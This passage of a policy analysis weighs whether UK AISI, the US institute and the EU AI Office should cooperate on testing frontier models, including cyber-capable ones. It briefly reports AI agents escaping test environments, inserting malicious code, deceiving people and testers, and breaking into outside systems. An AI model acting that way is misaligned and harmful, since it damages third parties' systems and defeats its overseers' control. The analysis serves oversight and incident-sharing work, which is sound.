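After lobbying from the EU, Anthropic proposed in late May to give ENISA access to Mythos. The two sides then spent months negotiating the type and extent of access, according to a Bloomberg report in Business Standard, *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). In June, before they had finished, the White House restricted foreign access to the model. It later eased the restrictions, but foreign institutions still did not know whether they could have access. An agency that had settled its terms in May might have had a few weeks with the model before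 the restrictions.

In July the Commission proposed a plan for AI and cyber security. The Commission still depended on American models, according to the headline of Euronews' *Brussels pitches AI cybersecurity plan amid dependence on US models* (2026).

On 10 September, Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. He credited "constructive engagement" with Anthropic, and there is no sign that the Commission used its new legal powers. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) overstated the access in its headline, since Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1 nine days earlier and ENISA's access did not include it. UK AISI did not have Mythos 5.1 either.

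OpenAI's offer also led to some access. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, an AFP report in The New Indian Express. These may have included GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission did not name it.

| Model | UK AISI | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Tested it in April 2026 | Commission still in talks with Anthropic in May |
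| Claude Mythos 5 | Had access before release, according to a minister | ENISA was testing it by 10 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | No access in September | No access in September |
| GPT-5.5 Cyber | Published an evaluation of GPT-5.5 in the spring; no information on the Cyber version | OpenAI offered access in May; outcome not confirmed |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested it before release | ENISA had access by 10 September |

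All the confirmed access went to ENISA, an agency based in Greece and separate from the AI Office. The Commission has not announced that the Office, which supervises these models under the AI Act, received Mythos 5 or Astra. ENISA's staff may well tell the Office what they learn from testing the models. Anthropic may have preferred an agency that would use the model to find software flaws and could not fine the company, though neither side has given that as a reason.

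The Office is paying others to build some of the testing capacity it lacked in 2025. In November 2026 it set up a consortium led by Capgemini, a French consulting firm, that includes the consultancy Wavestone and France's national measurement laboratory. According to ITPro's *Capgemini to lead EU consortium for AI safety and cyber risk assessment*, the members will develop tests of how well models can find and exploit software flaws, and will assess models at the Office's request. ITPro suggested that this could lead to compulsory audits before a model's release in the EU. That seems optimistic as long as most of the Office's powers begin only once a model is on the market. But the consortium should make the Office a more useful partner for other institutes by giving it tests of its own to offer.

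### The planned partnership with Britain

The Commission already has one arrangement with a British regulator, Ofcom, on online services. They plan joint training, expert discussions, and studies of subjects such as child protection and the transparency of online platforms, according to a research briefing from the European Parliament (2026). In November 2025, members of the Parliament welcomed the arrangement but asked Britain not to stray too far from the principles of the EU's main digital laws.

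AI safety came up a year later, at the second UK–EU summit, held in Brussels on 20 November 2026. The Council of the European Union's *Joint Statement of the European Union and the United Kingdom* (2026) sets out the leaders' wide-ranging conclusions. Paragraph 54 of 72 concerns the digital partnership, and Biometric Update found no further details in the document.

techUK's *What does the EU-UK Summit Joint Statement mean for tech?* quotes the paragraph in which EU and UK leaders announced a partnership "to deepen practical cooperation and to bring actions under a common structure". The areas it "could cover" are "artificial intelligence, including AI security and safety", secure connectivity, critical technologies such as quantum computing, digital wallets and credentials, trust services (including electronic signatures), online safety, and cooperation in international bodies. The two sides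 intend to launch the partnership in early 2027.

The wording "could cover" lets both sides drop AI from the final text. The paragraph does not mention UK AISI or the AI Office, and it contains no plan for joint tests, staff exchanges or access to models. The leaders have also yet to settle how the partnership will work. They stressed "safeguarding our regulatory autonomy" in a passage on science and technology quoted in ITPro's *UK-EU ‘digital partnership’ proposals welcomed by industry stakeholders*. The EU could therefore keep enforcing the AI Act, and Britain could keep testing models by consent, without either having to adopt the other's approach.

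Other parts of the joint statement may also help. The leaders promised to prepare better for cyber attacks, including through exercises, and planned a separate cyber dialogue for December. That dialogue could be a good place to discuss what UK AISI and ENISA have learned about models that find software flaws. The leaders also supported giving AI a prominent place on the agenda of Britain's G20 presidency.

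The partnership is already controversial in Britain because of digital identity. Three days after the summit, the Conservative MP David Davis asked Burnham in the House of Commons whether it could draw Britain into the EU's system of digital identity wallets. Burnham replied that Britain was not joining that system. techUK, a trade association, welcomed the partnership and the chance to cooperate on AI safety. It was more worried about the EU's proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which it said could cost British firms around £20 billion in public contracts. Its members have an interest in that argument, but a dispute over contracts could easily take up time that officials might otherwise spend on AI testing.

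Singapore and the EU signed their AI safety arrangement 21 months after their digital partnership. At that pace, UK AISI and the AI Office would have an arrangement in late 2028. Britain could move faster, because the AI Office did not exist when the Singapore partnership began, and the Singapore arrangement followed within ten months of the Office's creation. Officials would not have to wait for a UK–EU digital partnership either, since the Commission and Ofcom made their arrangement without one.

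## Should the British and American institutes sign agreements with the EU AI Office?

A short arrangement on testing methods and published results would probably benefit both UK AISI and the EU AI Office. An agreement to share confidential findings is harder to justify, because it could reduce Britain's early access to models, and EU law limits what the Office could give in return. The American institute has less reason to sign either agreement while its tasks include protecting US companies from foreign regulation.

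### The four options in the Oxford brief

The most detailed proposals are in a policy brief that Thurnherr and colleagues published through the University of Oxford on 11 March 2025. They divide the possible work of UK AISI and the Office into four levels of cooperation. In collaboration, staff from both bodies work on one problem together. In coordination, each body does its own work but adapts it so the results fit together. In communication, one body passes on information without expecting the other to act on it. In separation, the two work independently.

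Thurnherr and colleagues recommend that UK AISI and the EU AI Office collaborate where little of the information is sensitive and neither could do the job as well or as quickly alone. Standards are one example. Niestadt (2026) notes in *EU-UK digital cooperation* that the two sides already work on AI standards through CEN and CENELEC, the European standards bodies. Thurnherr and colleagues also recommend that UK AISI and the Office prepare together for AI summits and jointly test models already on the market.

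For most other evaluation work, they prefer coordination. The two bodies would measure and report a model's performance in consistent ways, agree on who tests which systems, and meet regularly to interpret the results. They suggest starting with a memorandum of understanding, which the Commission would have to sign because the Office cannot.

The two bodies would only need to communicate about incident reports, since they may not mean the same thing by "incident". If one body records an AI agent's failed attempt to leave its test environment and the other does not, adding up their reports would give a misleading total. Thurnherr and colleagues would therefore include a guide to each side's definitions with the reports. They would also have the two bodies keep some work separate, such as testing models for sensitive national security threats before release and monitoring cyber attacks on AI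 companies.

However, the brief lists ideas at all four levels for almost every function. For interpreting results, these range from accepting each other's findings to having both bodies interpret the same results independently. The brief asks policymakers to choose case by case and leaves the details to later work, so it is closer to a list of options than to a draft agreement.

### What later events have changed

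| Proposal in the brief | Level | Effect of later events |
|---|---|---|
| Common standards and summit positions | Collaboration | Stronger: Britain wants G20 standards, and EU leaders support a prominent place for AI on the agenda |
| Joint tests of released models | Collaboration | Stronger: both bodies took part in the same cyber tests in 2025 |
| Accepting each other's results | Collaboration | Weaker: the Office may now have to defend its evidence against a developer |
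| Researchers who rotate between the two | Collaboration | Little evidence either way |
| Specialising by strength | Coordination | Mostly stronger: the Office is paying outside experts to build tests |
| Sharing incident reports | Communication | Stronger: AI agents broke into outside systems in 2026 |
| Keeping sensitive pre-release tests apart | Separation | Stronger: the US government has restricted foreign access to models |

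UK AISI and the EU AI Office have jointly tested released models through the International Network without a bilateral agreement, so a new agreement would be useful only if it added something the Network does not already provide.

Accepting each other's results looks less realistic than it did in March 2025. The Office can now fine developers, and a company that faces a large fine will examine the evidence closely. The Office would struggle to rely on a British score if its own staff had not run the test and could not explain every setting.

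The division of labour that Thurnherr and colleagues proposed has held up better. They wanted UK AISI to lead on new methods, the most advanced capabilities and open-source software, and the Office to standardise evaluations, fit them into regulation and support outside evaluators. Each body now does roughly this. But they also hoped that the Office could use UK AISI's tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, which are among the tests Britain is least likely to hand over. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1.

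They also expected a British AI bill, and shared incident reports could help inform it. The government had still not produced a bill by November 2026, so Britain would enter any agreement having an institute that tests models but no equivalent of the AI Office.

### Do British testers and European regulators need each other?

Farrell (2026), in *How the EU and UK Can Learn From Anthropic's Mythos*, argues that Britain and the EU each have something the other lacks. UK AISI published its cyber tests of Mythos Preview within six days of Anthropic's announcement, and two days later the government wrote to British business leaders about the risk. But nobody in Britain could have ordered Anthropic to change the model or keep it off the market. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee similarly complains that voluntary cooperation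 does not guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when a company's safety assessment differs from the public one.

The Office has legal powers but has struggled to recruit. Farrell reports that the post of lead scientific adviser was still vacant in April 2026, well over a year after applications opened. The Office's technology specialists work on one-year contracts, renewable up to a total of six years. UK AISI can offer technical experts double the usual civil service salary, because the government counts the cost as capital spending on research.

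An agreement could combine British tests with the Office's legal powers. British testers would write a test and give it to the Office, which would run it using its legal right of access and could then require the developer to reduce any risk it found. If the developer fixed the model for all its customers, British users would benefit too.

However, the Office may be able to get much of this without an agreement. Inspect, UK AISI's testing software, is free to download, and the Office has hired a consortium to write cyber tests. Farrell wants the EU to copy Britain's approach to pay and recruitment, and does not call for an agreement either. Copying it would make the Office less dependent on British help in the long run, but recruitment takes years, and the Office cannot download UK AISI's private tests. For now, the argument is a good one for sharing methods but a weaker one for sharing confidential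 findings, since the Office can obtain its own findings once it has a good test.

Timing is a further difficulty, because UK AISI's work is most valuable before a model is released, while the Office's powers to test and restrict a model are much clearer afterward. Farrell argues that the AI Act applies from the start of training to any model a developer plans to sell in the EU, so the Office could have some oversight before release. The duty to notify the Commission about the most capable models supports his argument.

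### Would common methods save developers time?

Developers have to do a lot of work for each outside test. Their engineers set up secure access, explain how the model uses tools, and may have to prepare a version without safeguards. If UK AISI and the Office used the same software and asked for the same kind of access, a company could prepare once for both.

RUSI supports part of this argument. It says that standards for access to advanced models are fragmented, with AI companies setting them case by case for different parties. It calls for shared benchmarks and processes covering who gets access, how and when. Thurnherr and colleagues also give avoiding unnecessary duplication as one of the main reasons for coordination.

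An agreement would probably save developers only a modest amount of work, though. Companies let UK AISI test their models voluntarily, but they must satisfy the Office to sell in the EU. Passing a British test would not meet that requirement unless the Office agreed to accept the result. A second test is also useful when the first was faulty. Common methods would spare developers some preparation but would not halve the number of tests.

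### Incidents that cross borders

AI agents can damage a country's computer systems from abroad. UK AISI made this point during the dispute over access to American models, and EU officials have made it too. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarises a Politico report on a speech by Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief. She cited cases from the summer of 2026 in which AI agents had escaped their environments, inserted malicious code and deceived people. She called for closer cooperation among national AI safety bodies.

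If an AI agent broke into a Dutch company that supplies software to hospitals in Rotterdam and Leeds, the EU AI Office might hear of it first, because the AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents to it. The Office would then need to know whom to call in London, how quickly, and what it could say without revealing the developer's secrets. Officials can settle most of this beforehand in an agreement of a few pages.

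Cyber security agencies already warn each other about attacks, and Britain and the EU have held a formal cyber dialogue every December since 2023, according to Niestadt. These contacts may be enough if the agent exploited an ordinary software flaw. They may work less well if the important fact is that the model deceived its testers or ignored its instructions, because a cyber agency might not think to report that. An annual meeting is also far too slow for an emergency.

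The exchange of incident information could be lopsided. The Commons committee lists the absence of mandatory incident reporting among ten gaps in Britain's rules, so UK AISI would depend on whatever companies chose to tell it. Even so, the exchange is one of the best reasons for an agreement, because agreeing on contacts and definitions takes little effort and could matter a great deal in a serious incident.

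### Could Brussels replace Washington?

American decisions about access have become hard for other governments to predict. RUSI reports that the June 2026 directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 covered every foreign national, "whether inside or outside of the United States". Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* notes that three Japanese banks reportedly received access to Mythos after the US Treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. In September, after the Mythos 5.1 refusal, British officials told the Financial Times they saw signs of a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to Kelly.

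Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, conclude that UK AISI can no longer take its privileged access for granted. They recommend that the institute develop other kinds of work but do not propose an agreement with the Office. According to Niestadt, Britain and the EU share a broader interest in reducing their dependence on others for critical technologies.

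But the EU has few advanced models to offer. Kendall told reporters in April 2026 that the United States was home to five companies controlling about 70% of the world's AI computing power, according to Reuters. The EU had to wait for Mythos. It has France's Mistral, which was in talks with European banks in May about a cyber security model similar to Mythos, according to Semafor, but UK AISI could ask Mistral for access directly.

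The EU's main advantage is its market. A developer that wants European customers has to answer the Office's questions, and might find it easier to cooperate with Britain on the same terms. This leverage works against a reluctant company, but not when the US government forbids the company to share the model, which is the risk that worries Britain most.

### Would developers share less with Britain?

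UK AISI gets models early partly because it cannot punish anyone for what it finds. If its findings might reach the EU AI Office, a company could reasonably decide to give it a version with fewer tools, or to withhold the model until after launch. No major developer seems to have publicly threatened to do this, so the argument is based on companies' incentives.

Anthropic's behaviour fits fairly well with the idea that companies give access more readily to bodies that cannot fine them. The company let UK AISI test Mythos Preview in April 2026, but Semafor wrote in May that it had "denied" EU regulators access. The Commission's spokesman told reporters that there had been "good exchanges", according to The Decoder. When the EU finally received Mythos 5, access went to ENISA, which cannot fine the company. However, Anthropic had worked with UK AISI for about two years and had no similar history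 with the Office, which may explain the difference just as well.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests otherwise. It offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked, even though the Office was one of the possible recipients. Companies also seem to tolerate having a tester and a regulator in the same country. Britain's data protection regulator said in the summer of 2026 that it was looking into OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked other organisations, according to ITPro's *Reports*. OpenAI still let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its release.

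British MPs apparently see value in keeping technical assessment separate from regulation. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the committee wants a new regulator, separate from UK AISI, that could delay or prohibit a model's deployment. UK AISI would still supply technical evidence on which risks are acceptable. If Parliament agrees, developers will have to accept that UK AISI's findings can lead to regulation at home, so an agreement with the EU AI Office would add less to their worries.

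Until then, Britain has good reason to keep findings about unreleased models out of any agreement. It could state publicly that UK AISI will not give the Office a company's results without that company's consent. Sharing a test does not raise the same problem if the test contains nothing the developer supplied.

### Would Washington restrict access?

Britain has a lot to lose if American officials object. ITPro reported that Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, called Britain's access to models before release "really, really unique" and said that only the United States had anything similar. AP's *Cybersecurity executives urge the Trump administration to ease restrictions on Anthropic* (2026) explains that, under Trump's June 2026 executive order, federal officials may vet a model for up to a month before its public release if the developer agrees. If the White House were annoyed with Britain,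 it could use the whole month to delay Britain's access without publicly punishing it.

An agreement with a European regulator might annoy American officials. Bloomberg wrote in October, in an article carried by NDTV Profit, that UK AISI helps Britain play a different political role from Brussels, "which has aggressively regulated tech". American officials might value the institute less if they came to see it as a testing lab for the EU.

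There is little evidence that a modest agreement would have this effect. Government Technology's *UK and Germany to work together on AI Security* reports that Britain agreed to work with Germany, an EU member, on research, testing and standards. American companies still regained permission to share models with Britain in October. Avoiding an agreement with the Office offers no protection either, since UK AISI had none when the White House asked companies to withhold models from it.

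A fuller agreement would be riskier. If UK AISI could pass findings about American models to an authority that fines American companies, officials in Washington would have reason to object. Britain could reduce this risk by excluding those findings and by showing American officials the text before signing. Showing them the text would give Washington some influence over a European agreement. British ministers might find that awkward, but probably better than losing access.

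### More people who know the secret

Thurnherr and colleagues give the risk of a leak as one reason for keeping some work separate. That risk rises quickly as more organisations share a secret. If each organisation independently has a 2% chance of a serious leak in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4% with two organisations and almost 10% with five. The real chances are unknown, but sharing with more organisations will generally increase the risk.

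Sharing a finding with "the EU" could involve several organisations. In May 2026 the Commission had three candidates for using OpenAI's model, and the Office has since brought in outside companies to help with evaluations. UK AISI's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements, according to an opinion article in Mint's *AI oversight*. Britain would want similar obligations for everyone in Brussels who read its reports.

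A European official could read a finding in London without taking a copy, or UK AISI could describe the danger without giving the method. The Commission could also name the few people allowed to see each report. These limits on sharing are worth the trouble for an urgent danger but hard to justify for routine results, especially when the Office can run its own test after release.

Methods carry much less risk, but some are still sensitive. A set of maths problems can go to anyone, whereas a test that asks for each step in making a pathogen might help someone who wants to make one. Even a minimal agreement would need to exclude such tests or limit who can see them.

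### Regulatory autonomy

Neither Britain nor the EU wants the other to decide which AI models are acceptable. The Trade and Cooperation Agreement, the main treaty on their relations since Brexit, recognises each side's "right to regulate". Their leaders again mentioned regulatory autonomy when they announced plans for a digital partnership in November 2026. In 2025, Britain also declined to sign the Paris AI summit declaration, which many EU countries supported.

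Governments can use the same tests and still set different rules. Suppose the British institute and the AI Office both find that a model completes a simulated network attack in three of ten attempts. The Office could ask the developer to restrict the model, while British ministers could allow it and warn companies to improve their defences. Thurnherr and colleagues also accept that Britain and the EU may set different risk thresholds.

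Personal data offers a precedent for cooperation between separate legal systems. Niestadt explains that in December 2025 the Commission found British protections "essentially equivalent" to the EU's and renewed its decisions allowing personal data to move freely to Britain until December 2031. But the arrangement also gives Britain a reason not to change its data law too much, which is the kind of pressure that defenders of autonomy fear.

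They can also point to a paragraph from the November summit, quoted by techUK, under which Britain would ensure outcomes consistent with the relevant EU measures whenever the two sides agree to cooperate on a particular supply chain. The listed supply chains include emerging technologies. An AI agreement would raise the same concern if it made European methods compulsory for UK AISI, but not if it were an exchange of methods that either side could ignore.

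### Shared mistakes

Two institutes that use the same test will make the same mistakes. If every institute had run the Network's agent task with the wrong file name, and nobody had read the records, they would all have reported that the model was weaker than it was. Their matching results would have made the error look like a reliable finding. Developers might also train their models to do well on a test that every government used.

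This objection follows from how testing works, and the brief's suggestion of separate interpretations partly supports it. But sharing also helps people find mistakes, as the Network's teams did when they compared their maths scores.

UK AISI and the Office could share some of their tests and keep the rest private. UK AISI already had many private cyber challenges in 2024. The two bodies could compare scores on the shared tests to check whether they were measuring in the same way, and use the private tests to find some of what the shared ones missed.

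The danger is at least as great under a minimal agreement as under a fuller one, because the two sides would still be sharing methods. A fuller agreement might reduce the danger, since testers could read each other's detailed records.

### Is another document worth the time?

Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn UK AISI against overstretching its technical staff and say it should concentrate on work where it adds unique value. They were discussing other possible tasks, such as funding research, but negotiating with Brussels could also distract the people who test models. Thurnherr and colleagues accept that institutes should not pursue cooperation that takes a lot of effort and brings one side little benefit.

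The Office may have even less time to spare. In October 2026 Uuk reported criticism within the EU of the pace and resourcing of AI Act enforcement. The EU's arrangement with Singapore and Britain's with Canada have produced little visible work, and one between UK AISI and the Office could easily produce just as little.

A useful agreement would name one task, the people responsible and a date. For example, the two bodies could promise to test a particular open-weight model by June and publish their settings and scores in July. If neither side can spare two or three people for that, they probably shouldn't sign anything.

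### An agreement between the US institute and the Office

American companies could gain more than British ones from a common transatlantic approach, because they make most of the models that the Office will examine. Developers would know what to expect if European tests resembled American ones. The American institute could encourage this by explaining its methods to the Office. It already has some influence through the Network's guidance.

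The political obstacles are much greater for the American institute than for the British one. If the American institute gave the Office findings about an American model and the Office then fined the developer, the institute would have helped a foreign regulator do something it is mandated to resist. Developers could also complain that they had shared their models with the US government only for national security testing.

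The EU and the United States also disagree about regulation. Uuk reports that Virkkunen promised to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American opposition, and that the EU has backed a proposal led by Finland and Norway for an international body to monitor AI safety. Trump has called fears about AI's existential risks a "hoax". American officials could therefore read even a technical document as support for European rules.

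European officials might suspect that Washington wanted American tests to replace the Office's checks. They would also struggle to find a stable partner. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that Chris Fall resigned as head of the American institute in July 2026 after three months in the job.

Restarting the technical dialogue of 2024 would be more realistic than signing an agreement. Chinese open-weight models would be a good subject because both sides can download them, testing them need not reveal an American company's secrets, and the American institute already examines models from rival countries. The Office would want to know whether the models were safe to sell in Europe, while the American institute would want to know how capable they were, but both could use much of the same evidence.

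A change in American law could make a fuller agreement easier. In July 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, introduced the Frontier Act, which Transformer says would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If Congress passed it, the United States would have powers a little closer to the Office's. American officials would then find it harder to object to such powers in principle, though they might still object when a European authority used them against an American company.

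### A minimal agreement or a fuller one?

A minimal agreement would cover methods and published results, and Britain's memorandum with Australia is a rough model for it. A fuller agreement would add joint tests and confidential findings. The table shows how far each objection applies to each version of an agreement between Britain and the EU.

| Objection | Minimal agreement | Fuller agreement |
|---|---|---|
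| Developers share less with UK AISI | Hardly applies | Serious for findings about unreleased models |
| Washington restricts access | Possible but unlikely | Plausible if American companies' results reach the Office |
| Secrets leak | Applies to dangerous test material | Applies to most confidential findings |
| Loss of regulatory autonomy | Weak if either side may ignore the other's methods | Stronger if results have legal effect |
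| Common blind spots | Applies | Applies, though shared records help testers find errors |
| Time spent on a symbolic document | The main objection | More staff time, but potentially more useful work |

A minimal agreement would give the Office better tests, spare developers some preparation and allow general warnings about incidents. It would do little to reduce dependence on the American government. A fuller agreement could make warnings more specific and give each side results it could not obtain alone, but only if developers and the American government kept providing the models.

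Joint tests are not the main source of risk in the fuller agreement. UK AISI and the Office could avoid most objections about secrecy and access by testing an open-weight model together and publishing everything. They could therefore add one such test to a minimal agreement and leave sharing confidential findings for later.

The other reason to wait is the AI Act's confidentiality rule, under which UK AISI probably does not qualify to receive the Office's company files. A new British regulator of the kind the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommends probably would qualify, if Britain also agreed to protect the information. The Office could then exchange company files with that regulator and testing methods with UK AISI, so Britain could get a fuller agreement without turning UK AISI into a regulator.
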